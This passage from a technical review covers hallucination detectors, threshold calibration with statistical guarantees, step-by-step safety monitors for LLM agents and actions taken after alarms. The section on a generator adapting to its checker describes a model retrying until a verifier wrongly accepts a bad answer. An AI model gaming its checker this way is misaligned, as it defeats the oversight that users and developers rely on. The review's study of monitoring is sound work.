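| LettuceDetect (2025) | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, prompted | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| MiniCheck-7B | not applicable | 0.67 |

Flagging every answer in this test would give an F1 of 0.67, so the older detectors' scores for whole answers are less impressive than they look. MiniCheck, a detector for claims in prose, flagged every answer. The model card *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* reports a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, which is chance, for both large prompted models. It says these detectors flag too much because newly written code doesn't appear word for word in the source.

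The new detector also found spans in tool output with an F1 of 0.72. On RAGTruth, it scored higher than the 2025 version for whole answers (81.8% against 79.2%) but lower for spans (57.4% against 58.9%).

The gap on code probably overstates the new detector's advantage in practice. The detector was trained on errors that the same process had inserted into other projects, so it may have learned what those insertions look like, while the prompted models had no examples. Niu and colleagues collected natural errors for RAGTruth because artificial ones can differ substantially from them. Both prompted models are also open, and the strongest closed models may do better.

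### HaluGate, a pipeline for live traffic

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced HaluGate in December 2025. It is part of the project's Semantic Router, software that sits between users and models. vLLM lists hallucination detection among the functions of the router's first major release. HaluGate deals with cases where a tool returns correct data and the generator misreports it. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the generator answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

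HaluGate first uses a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer will need a factual check. The classifier should select a question about Einstein's birth and skip a request for a poem, where a detector might flag every invented detail. It was right on 96.4% of validation examples. If a prompt needs checking but no tool has returned any data, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified without judging it.

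When tool data are available, HaluGate compares the answer with them using a token labeller modelled on LettuceDetect. By default, the labeller flags tokens whose probability of being unsupported is at least about 0.8 and joins them into spans, such as "1950" and "500 meters". An entailment model then checks each span against the tool data. HaluGate reports the span as an error if the data contradict it and as unverifiable if they neither entail nor contradict it. If the data entail the span, HaluGate drops the flag.

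vLLM added the entailment step because the labeller reached an F1 of only 59% on hallucinated tokens. It missed nearly half of them, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. A single model that also had to name the type of error did much worse, with an F1 of 21.7%.

The entailment step can remove false alarms but can't recover hallucinated tokens that the labeller missed. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 hallucinated tokens. At the reported error rates, the labeller flags about 80 tokens, of which 53 are hallucinated. Even if the entailment step removed the other 27 and kept every correct flag, recall would still be 53%, and F1 would rise only to about 69%. vLLM's post gives no accuracy figure for the complete pipeline, so the actual improvement is unknown.

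The delay is short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as a typical time to generate an answer.

| Step | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool data | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token labeller | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment model | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These figures must be for fairly short sources, because vLLM also reports that detection takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms with 16,000. The filter saves time by skipping the check for some requests. vLLM reports a 72.2% gain in efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that about 35% of queries are non-factual, because skipping those would avoid only about a third of the checks.

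### Using the neighbouring tokens

Hallucinated words tend to come in runs. In RAGTruth, the word after a hallucinated one is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the word after a supported one. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* uses this pattern to improve weak signals.

The method describes each word with 33 numbers. Some record whether the word and its neighbours appear in the source. Others come from an entailment model or from TinyLlama, a small open model used to measure how predictable the word is. A small recurrent network then processes the words in both directions, carrying information from each word to the next.

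On RAGTruth, the network reached an AUROC of 0.840. A simple classifier that used the same 33 numbers but judged each word separately reached 0.730. When the experimenter shuffled the words before training and testing the network, its score fell to 0.791, so much of its advantage came from word order. The best entailment measure alone reached 0.641. It gave each whole sentence one set of scores, so it couldn't distinguish a wrong date from the correct words around it, and it used only the first 400 words of the source.

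As in Gupta and Buscaldi's experiment, the detector had a high AUROC but flagged rare errors poorly. Only 5.6% of the words are hallucinated, and the detector's span F1 was 0.394, well below LettuceDetect's 0.589. A version that reads only forwards, as a detector must while the generator is still writing, had an AUROC of 0.802.

### Checking reasoning without a source

In mathematics, the question often contains everything needed to check the answer, so an estimator can look for mistakes without a separate source. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to score each token in a worked solution. Earlier detectors usually scored whole steps, which is difficult when a solution doesn't divide neatly into steps.

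The training labels came from four language models, which each looked for mistakes in solutions by GPT-4o-mini. A program matched their findings to the exact words in the solutions and combined them into a score between 0 and 1 for each token. Treating the four models equally gave labels with an F1 of 60.2% against those from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. Giving more weight to the more reliable models raised the F1 to 78.2%. Training also gave extra weight to mistaken tokens because they are rare.

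The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 63.6% on flawed solutions to Math-500, a standard set of problems. The same model scored 9.9% before training, and QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.1%. Larger detectors scored only slightly higher (64.6% at 8 billion parameters), but they wrongly flagged fewer tokens in correct solutions, about 1.3% for the largest compared with about 5% for the smallest. In a correct solution of 300 tokens, that averages about 4 false flags for the largest and 15 for the smallest. A system that withheld every solution with a flagged token could lose many correct ones, unless the false flags were concentrated in a few solutions.

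The largest detector's F1 fell to 41.4% on math solutions written by a different generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to between 41% and 49% on programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding programs to the training data raised F1 on the programs to between 70% and 74%, but adding Gemini's solutions raised F1 on Gemini's math to only 42.5%. A detector that uses only text can run on any generator's answers, but its performance may depend on the kinds of mistakes in its training examples.

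### Predicting errors from the question and answer

A question such as "Who won the 1962 cup final?" contains no premises from which to check the answer. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, trained an auxiliary model to estimate the chance that a particular generator's answer is right. Their method, APRICOT, needs only the generator's questions and answers, and works in four steps:

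1. The generator answers a large set of questions with known answers.
2. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program groups similar questions together.
3. The generator's accuracy within each group becomes the target for every question in it.
4. The auxiliary model learns to predict that target from the text of the question and answer.

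Suppose a group contains five questions about cup finals, and the generator answers three correctly. All five questions get a target of 0.6, including the two it answered incorrectly. If the auxiliary model predicts 0.8 for one of the five, its loss on that question is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

Ulmer and colleagues compared this with a version trained on labels marking each answer right or wrong. They used answers from Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 to questions from TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversations about passages. The table shows AUROC.

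| Generator and questions | Token probabilities | Stated percentage | Auxiliary model, individual labels | Auxiliary model, group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The auxiliary model ranked answers best in all four cases, though its advantage over token probabilities was small on trivia. It wasn't always the best calibrated. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the percentages generated by GPT-3.5 itself.

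Ulmer and colleagues found that the auxiliary model did fairly well from the question alone, so it partly learns which kinds of question the generator tends to get wrong. Adding the answer improved the results, and adding the generator's written reasoning improved them further. But the training targets are accuracy rates for groups of questions, which don't directly teach the auxiliary model to score a right answer above a wrong one for the same question. It can learn that the generator often gets cup finals wrong without being able to tell whether an answer about the 1962 final is right. If the developer replaces the generator with a better one, those accuracy rates go out of date.

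### Using another model's internal states

An open model can process the finished text and supply internal signals in place of the generator's, as Rathmayr and colleagues' observer, described earlier, does. The simplest signals are the open model's token probabilities, but these may show little about whether the generator was guessing. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, TinyLlama's entropy detected hallucinated words with an AUROC of only 0.551.

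An open model's internal states are more useful when the model also has the source. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) gave a source, a question and a finished answer to a small open model, the proxy. They measured how much each of its attention heads drew on the source, how widely that attention spread, how strongly each layer responded, and other properties. A set of standard classifiers trained on labelled answers turned these measurements into a risk score. The two kinds of attention measurement accounted for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the classifiers, so the method mainly detects a mismatch between the answer and the source and doesn't recover the generator's own uncertainty.

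Seven proxies with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth. The smallest reached 0.825, so a developer might gain little from a larger one. Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.879 or more on RAGTruth. The two experiments tested different sets of answers, but their results don't suggest that the more elaborate measurements are better.

Singh and colleagues also report similar results for each of the six generators in RAGTruth. But their copy of the data didn't record which generator wrote each answer, and they formed the groups artificially, so these results aren't evidence that the method works equally well on all six. The same documents may also appear in both training and testing if they divided the data by answer instead of by source.

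When Singh and colleagues tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they hadn't used for training, AUROC fell to between 0.733 and 0.768. Balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below that of an earlier version of MiniCheck, which uses only text. They attribute the gap to document length. They had cut training sources to 1,200 characters, while documents in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Several measurements that had indicated a hallucination on short sources indicated the opposite on longer ones.

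## How is the alarm threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

Chow's rule gives an alarm threshold only when the developer knows how bad an error is and has accurate probabilities, so developers usually fit the threshold to labelled examples. Statistical methods can then put an upper limit on how often the fitted threshold leads to errors on new cases.

### Limiting errors among released answers

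The simplest method, described earlier, picks the loosest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set. But a strict threshold may release only a few calibration answers, so the observed error rate can be far from the true one. If it releases 20 answers and one is wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but a system with a true error rate of 22% would do this well about one time in twenty.

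A safer method compares the target with an upper bound on the true error rate. One such bound, Hoeffding's, is

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of calibration answers released and γ is the chance the developer will accept that the bound is too low. With 10 errors in 200 released answers and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.087, or about 14%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probabilities of each number of errors, is only about 8%. With a target of 10%, the developer could use this threshold under Clopper–Pearson but not under Hoeffding.

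Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn these bounds into a method called CIC:

1. The developer fixes a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, the method computes an upper bound on the error rate among released answers, with γ = δ/K.
3. It chooses the loosest candidate whose bound is within the target α. If there is none, it reports that the target is unattainable.

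Testing 100 candidates gives 100 chances for a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α to pass by luck. Dividing δ by K, the number of candidates, keeps the probability that the method returns such a threshold at or below δ.

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table shows results for four of the models on TriviaQA, with a 5% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound.

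| Generator | Error rate without abstention | Error rate among released answers | Coverage | Splits with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |

A more accurate generator doesn't always get more coverage. Qwen2.5 14B made fewer errors than Llama but had to withhold more answers, presumably because semantic entropy ranked its answers less well. The choice of bound also matters, since with Hoeffding's bound six of the seven models had no usable threshold in any split. But at a 10% target, both bounds gave one for every model in every split.

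*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the abstention rate that holds for any distribution of data, so sometimes no method could abstain less often.

CIC's results warrant caution for three reasons. First, the theorem counts returning no threshold as a success, so the guarantee gives little assurance about the rare threshold returned in a hard case. For Vicuna 7B, CIC returned a threshold in only one split, and the error rate there was above the target. Second, the experiments used δ for every candidate instead of δ/K. Dong and Shinnou justify this by testing the candidates in order, but that argument requires stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm continues past it. Third, they counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. An answer with a wrong date in an otherwise matching sentence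 could therefore be labeled correct, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors the labels miss.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average loss on a new case. The loss might be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which

(total loss on n calibration examples + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

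The extra 1 stands for the new case. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. Its loss is unknown, so the formula uses the largest possible loss.

The proof requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss, but selective risk, the error rate among released answers, can fall when the threshold is loosened. In the first section's table of ten invented answers, raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.12 releases two more answers, both correct, so the error rate falls from one in five to one in seven.

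Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. That share can only rise as the threshold loosens, but limiting it guarantees less. If a system answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of its released answers are wrong. Newer methods limit selective risk itself. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one, LEC, that rewrites the target as a condition on an average and so permits a less cautious threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods control different quantities, so they can't simply be ranked from weak to strong.

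### Separate thresholds for groups

The overall error rate can stay within its limit while one group of questions has a much higher rate. Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% target and δ = 0.05. They set one threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, judging difficulty by the model's own confidence, and then applied it to a mix in which half the questions were hard. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. When they set a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate did not exceed 10% in any trial.

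Their full method, HG-CRC, also divides δ among the groups, so that one guarantee covers all of them. It tries a question's group threshold first. If it would withhold the answer at that threshold, it tries a more general one, calibrated on the questions that the group thresholds left unanswered. On an unchanged mix of questions, HG-CRC lowered Qwen3-4B's error rate from 7.0% to 1.8% and its coverage from 85% to 48%. The target allowed an error rate of 10%, so the method withheld many more answers than the target required.

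Part of this caution comes from the amount of data each group needs. Even if none of the n released calibration answers is wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound is within α only when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n must be at least 29. If the developer divides δ equally among five groups, n must be at least 44 for each group.

Even when the mix of questions didn't change, the single threshold exceeded the target in 11% of trials, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but they also tried 100 candidate thresholds without dividing δ among them, which probably contributed.

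No calibration method can make up for a poor score. Salem and colleagues found that the single threshold released 85% of Qwen3-4B's answers when the score was the probability of the chosen option, but only 5% when it came from a linear probe.

### Why a text in progress is harder

An estimator that checks a text while the generator is writing has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of flagging good text. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is

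1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) works with texts of about 120 tokens and calculates that a 1% false alarm rate for the whole text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. It instead reports the average number of good tokens before a false alarm. An average of 100 tokens corresponds to a 1% rate per token, and at that rate about 70% of good 120-token texts would set off an alarm if the checks were independent. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the real percentage is usually lower, but it can still be far above 1%.

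Making the scores well calibrated doesn't solve this, or even guarantee a low false alarm rate for a single check. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, adapted here to 20,000 answers. An estimator gives 19,800 of them a 0.5% chance of being right and the other 200 a 50% chance. Both estimates are accurate, so 99 answers in the first group and 100 in the second are right. If the system flags every answer with less than a 1% chance of being right, it flags 99 of the 199 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

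Calibrating on whole texts accounts for the repeated checks without assuming that they are independent. A system raises an alarm on a text if any of the text's scores crosses the threshold, so only the worst score matters. The developer runs the estimator on each good calibration text, records the worst score, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores crosses it. For example, a good text with risk scores of 0.02, 0.31 and 0.08 counts once, as 0.31.

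An alarm can also wait for several flagged tokens in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared alarms that required 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flags, each with a false alarm limit of 5%. Requiring a longer run filtered out isolated flags on good answers, so the threshold could be lower and more tokens were above it. The first alarm still came no earlier, because the system had to wait for the run to finish.

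### E-valuator: adding up the evidence

The worst score alone doesn't show how the scores develop, and several mediocre scores may be stronger evidence of failure than one bad one. Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator to use the whole sequence of scores. They built it for agents, language models that carry out a task in steps, such as searching the web and then reasoning about the results. A second model, called a verifier, scores the work after each step.

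E-valuator combines the scores so far into a likelihood ratio:

M = probability of these scores in a failing sequence ÷ probability of these scores in a succeeding sequence

In an invented example, the verifier gives only low or high scores. The first score is low in 40% of failing sequences and 20% of succeeding ones. M is therefore 0.4/0.2 = 2 after a low first score and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after a high one. Among succeeding sequences, M averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

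M starts at 1, and its average in succeeding sequences stays at 1 after every further step. This limits how often it can become large. If M reached 20 in more than 5% of succeeding sequences, stopping each of them at that moment would make the average greater than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument:

probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a succeeding sequence ≤ α

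For a 5% false alarm limit, the threshold is therefore 20, however many steps the agent takes.

The inequality requires the exact ratio, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it by training a simple classifier for each step. If g is the classifier's estimate of the chance of success given the scores so far, and π is the overall success rate, then

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

With π = 0.6 and g = 0.2, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

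E-valuator sets its threshold from data instead of using 1/α, because the estimates contain errors. It takes a separate set of successful sequences and records the highest value of M in each. It then uses binomial probabilities to choose one of those values as the threshold, high enough to keep the false alarm rate within α with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of successful sequences, n, must satisfy the same condition as before, (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest of the 59 values. With fewer, E-valuator never raises an alarm. Neither failed sequences nor the examples used to train the classifiers count towards this minimum.

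To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, including the chance of an unlucky calibration set, the developer must choose α and δ that add up to at most 5%. Sadhuka and colleagues give nine tenths of the limit to α and one tenth to δ, which raises the minimum calibration set size to 116.

They compared methods on six datasets. The table shows results for the multi-fact questions in HotpotQA, with a loose false alarm limit of 40%.

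| Method | False alarm rate | Failing sequences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, threshold not calibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold calibrated on worst scores | 12% | 36% |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught the most failures. The calibrated threshold on the verifier's score flagged less than a third of the good sequences it was allowed to flag. This may be because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probabilities as text. Models tend to write round numbers, so many sequences may have had the same worst score, in which case no threshold would have flagged close to 40% of the good ones.

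On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to flag a failing solution at a 30% limit, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. In one setting, stopping early used 16% fewer tokens than running every solution to the end, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%.

### A single calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether so much machinery is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimator's safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. They set λ by conformal risk control, which is valid here because raising λ can only increase the number of false alarms. The method takes the largest λ for which

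n/(n + 1) × F + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of good calibration sequences, F is the share of them that λ would flag, and ε is the target. With n = 199 and ε = 0.05, if k sequences are flagged, the left side is (k + 1)/200. It must be at most 0.05, so k can be at most 9.

This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 199, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A developer who needs more certainty can require the limit to hold for all but a small share of calibration sets. With α = δ = 0.05, E-valuator's rule would allow the threshold to flag at most 4 of the 199 sequences. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a high-probability version of their monitor.

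In the mathematics experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved MATH problems step by step. Claude was right 90% of the time and Mistral 26%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a separate model that others had trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scored each step. Both versions of the single threshold stayed within their false alarm limits. The version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% with Mistral.

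The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than E-valuator. However, each method's average includes only the wrong solutions it caught. Schirmer and colleagues note that the E-valuator versions caught more of them, and if the extra ones were hard cases whose errors became clear only late in the solution, they would make E-valuator look slower.

The two studies differ on how many failures a single threshold catches. In the first, the single threshold was much weaker than E-valuator, while in the second, its high-probability version roughly matched the calibrated E-valuator. The studies used different verifiers, and the likelihood ratio may add little when the step-by-step score is already good. A developer with a few hundred labelled sequences could try both methods.

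The quality of the score made a larger difference. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external verifier with the lowest token probability in each step, which the generator provides with almost no extra computation. For Mistral, at a false alarm target of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from more than 90% to about 50%. The external verifier detects more errors but takes substantial computation, because it is a second language model with 7 billion parameters that has to run at every step.

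### What an alarm is worth

A limit on the false alarm rate restricts only how often good answers are flagged, so it doesn't determine what share of alarms are correct. Suppose 10% of 1,000 answers are bad, and the system flags 70% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. It then flags 70 bad answers and 90 good ones, so only about 44% of its alarms are correct.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
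|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 alarms, or 44%, are correct. Even so, only 30 of the 840 released answers are bad, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.6%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 90 good answers that were wrongly flagged. Deleting them is a heavy loss, but sending them for a quick check may not be.

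Switching to a more accurate generator can greatly reduce the share of alarms that are correct, even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong solutions and flags 30% of right ones. With a generator that is right 26% of the time, as Mistral was, about 90% of alarms would be correct. With one that is right 90% of the time, as Haiku was, only 25% would be.

Developers who care more about missed errors than false alarms can apply Schirmer and colleagues' formula to bad calibration sequences and choose the least sensitive threshold that misses no more than a permitted share of them. A single threshold generally can't meet strict limits on both the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because lowering one raises the other.

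### When the guarantees fail

All the guarantees so far assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change of subject, prompt or generator can break this assumption, and Salem and colleagues found that a new prompt alone could push the error rate well above its target. If the threshold comes from worst scores and users start asking for longer answers, each answer gets more checks than the calibration texts did, so false alarms become more common.

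Incorrect labels can also spoil the calibration. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%. Most of the answers were right, so most flips made a right answer look wrong and the method became too cautious. A lenient grader that marks wrong answers as right would instead make the system release more errors than the target allows.

One response to changing data is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer to do this. Its method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those with higher weights. If the user rejects an answer, every threshold that would have released it loses weight. ExAUL's guarantee doesn't assume that questions come from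 a fixed source.

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on 15,000 questions in simulated conversations, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate among released answers ended at about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. The proven limit is much higher, at about 20% after 15,000 questions with 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, and it is higher still if the system often abstains. This limit also applies only to the stream of questions as a whole. On a mix of two datasets, the error rate was 16% to 21% on the harder one and 5% to 7% on the easier one. Language models gave the feedback in these tests, and real users who don't know the answer may approve a plausible mistake.

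### A generator that adapts to its checker

The assumptions also fail when the generator can keep trying until the estimator accepts an answer. Suppose the estimator wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers. If the generator produces 20 bad answers and the estimator's mistakes are independent, the estimator has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. The chance may be higher if the generator learns from each rejection, because it can move towards the kinds of mistake that the estimator misses.

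Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, calibrate on complete runs of the loop instead of single proposals. They need a log of past runs in which a check that uses more resources has labelled the proposals right or wrong. For each new proposal, they compare the verifier's recent scores with those at the same round of past runs. The result is an e-value, a number that measures the evidence that the proposal is right.

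The method divides the error allowance among the rounds. With 50 equal rounds and a 10% target, a proposal accepted on its own needs an e-value of at least

1 ÷ (0.10 × 1/50) = 500

The method also accepts two proposals together if each reaches 250. Both requirements are very strict, so Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can relax them. Standard conformal risk control isn't valid for this step because loosening the requirements can reduce errors as well as increase them. A looser rule may accept a correct proposal early and stop the loop before a bad one comes up. Their replacement keeps only settings that would be safe whatever happened in the new run. This guarantees a limit on the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong, however the generator adapts during a run.

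In a simulation where the verifier's scores gradually became misleading, an average of 8.2% of accepted proposals were wrong at the 10% error target. Hegazy and colleagues also tried the method on protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the verifier and the slower AlphaFold 3 to determine which designs succeeded. With higher error targets, the system returned more designs, but more of them failed.

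The new run must still resemble the logged ones. If a developer retrains the generator to get higher scores from the verifier, the loop may no longer behave as it did in the old log. Collecting a new log could take a lot of work, since the protein experiment used 300 labelled runs of 30 rounds for each generator.

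## What can the system do after an alarm?

After an alarm, the system can stop, look for evidence, adjust the generator or pass the question to someone else. The choice largely determines how many false alarms a developer can accept, because some actions discard a good answer and others only delay it.

| Action | What it needs | Main cost | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or withhold | Only the alarm | Lost answers | A good answer disappears |
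| Look up evidence | A search tool and useful documents | Searching and rewriting | Delay, and sometimes a worse answer |
| Adjust hidden states | Access to the generator's internals | Training the adjustment | Possibly a worse answer |
| Hand over | A stronger model or a person | Extra computation or staff time | Unnecessary work |
| Ask the user | A user who can reply | An extra turn of conversation | A pointless question |

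### Stopping

The simplest action is to return "I don't know" as soon as any token scores above the threshold. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones.

In Obeso and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate with every model. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

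Losing half the right answers to avoid errors is easier to justify when the generator is usually wrong. Suppose an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. For a generator with 24 right answers and 56 wrong ones, losing 12 right answers is worthwhile if the system also avoids more than 12 errors. For a generator with 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the system would lose 35 right answers to avoid at most 10 errors, which could never be worthwhile.

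Stopping also works better for short answers than for long ones. A long answer gives the estimator more chances to raise a false alarm, and if the system stops because of a single flagged date, the user loses the rest of the answer.

A system can instead finish the answer and then decide whether to release it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that needs no training and no access to the generator's internals. It computes

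S = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55.

The gate released every answer to the ten answerable questions. With GPT-4o, it also released answers to seven of the ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, where the system should have abstained, because the model picked one source and kept to it. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for such answers are A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, which give S = 0.54, just low enough for release. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was insufficient avoided all seven errors but made it withhold an answer to one of the ten answerable questions. Combining the instruction with the gate gave the same result as the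 instruction alone. The gate was more useful with the older GPT-3.5. On 100 questions that came with no evidence, GPT-3.5 followed the instruction only 62 times, while the gate blocked all 100 answers.

### Looking up evidence

Searching for evidence gives the system a chance to answer correctly instead of withholding the answer. Many systems search once, using the user's question, before the generator starts to write. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which can also search during the answer:

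1. The generator drafts the next sentence without new documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the improbable tokens or has a model write a question about them.
4. The generator rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its input and moves on to the next one.

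A search query copied from the draft may repeat the draft's error. In one example, the generator writes "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", although he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for that sentence could return misleading pages, so the system can instead search for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", which doesn't include the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a version of GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions from each dataset. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require two facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?", and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need common sense. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference.

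| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 |
| One search, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Search at every sentence, using the previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 |
| Search at every sentence, using the draft of the next one | 48.8 | not reported |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of FLARE's advantage came from what it searched for rather than when it searched. Using the next sentence as the query instead of the previous one added almost ten points, even when the system searched at every sentence. Removing improbable words from the query accounts for most or all of the remaining two points.

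The alarm mattered more on StrategyQA, where searching once for every question lowered accuracy. FLARE's accuracy also fell when it ran searches for more than half of the sentences. A good alarm therefore improves answers partly by preventing unnecessary searches.

FLARE gave no significant gain on short conversational replies or on a set of open-ended questions that require long explanations. It also needs more computation, because the generator has to restart after each search and, in a simple implementation, reprocess the earlier text.

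### Choosing which uncertain words matter

FLARE's threshold treats all improbable tokens alike, including ones with little effect on the facts. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, proposed a score that takes a token's importance into account:

score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s

The attention term measures how strongly later tokens attend to this one. The term s is 1 for most words but 0 for common ones such as "the", so common words always score 0, however high their entropy. In a made-up example, a surname with an entropy of 1.5 and an attention of 0.6 scores 1.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.9.

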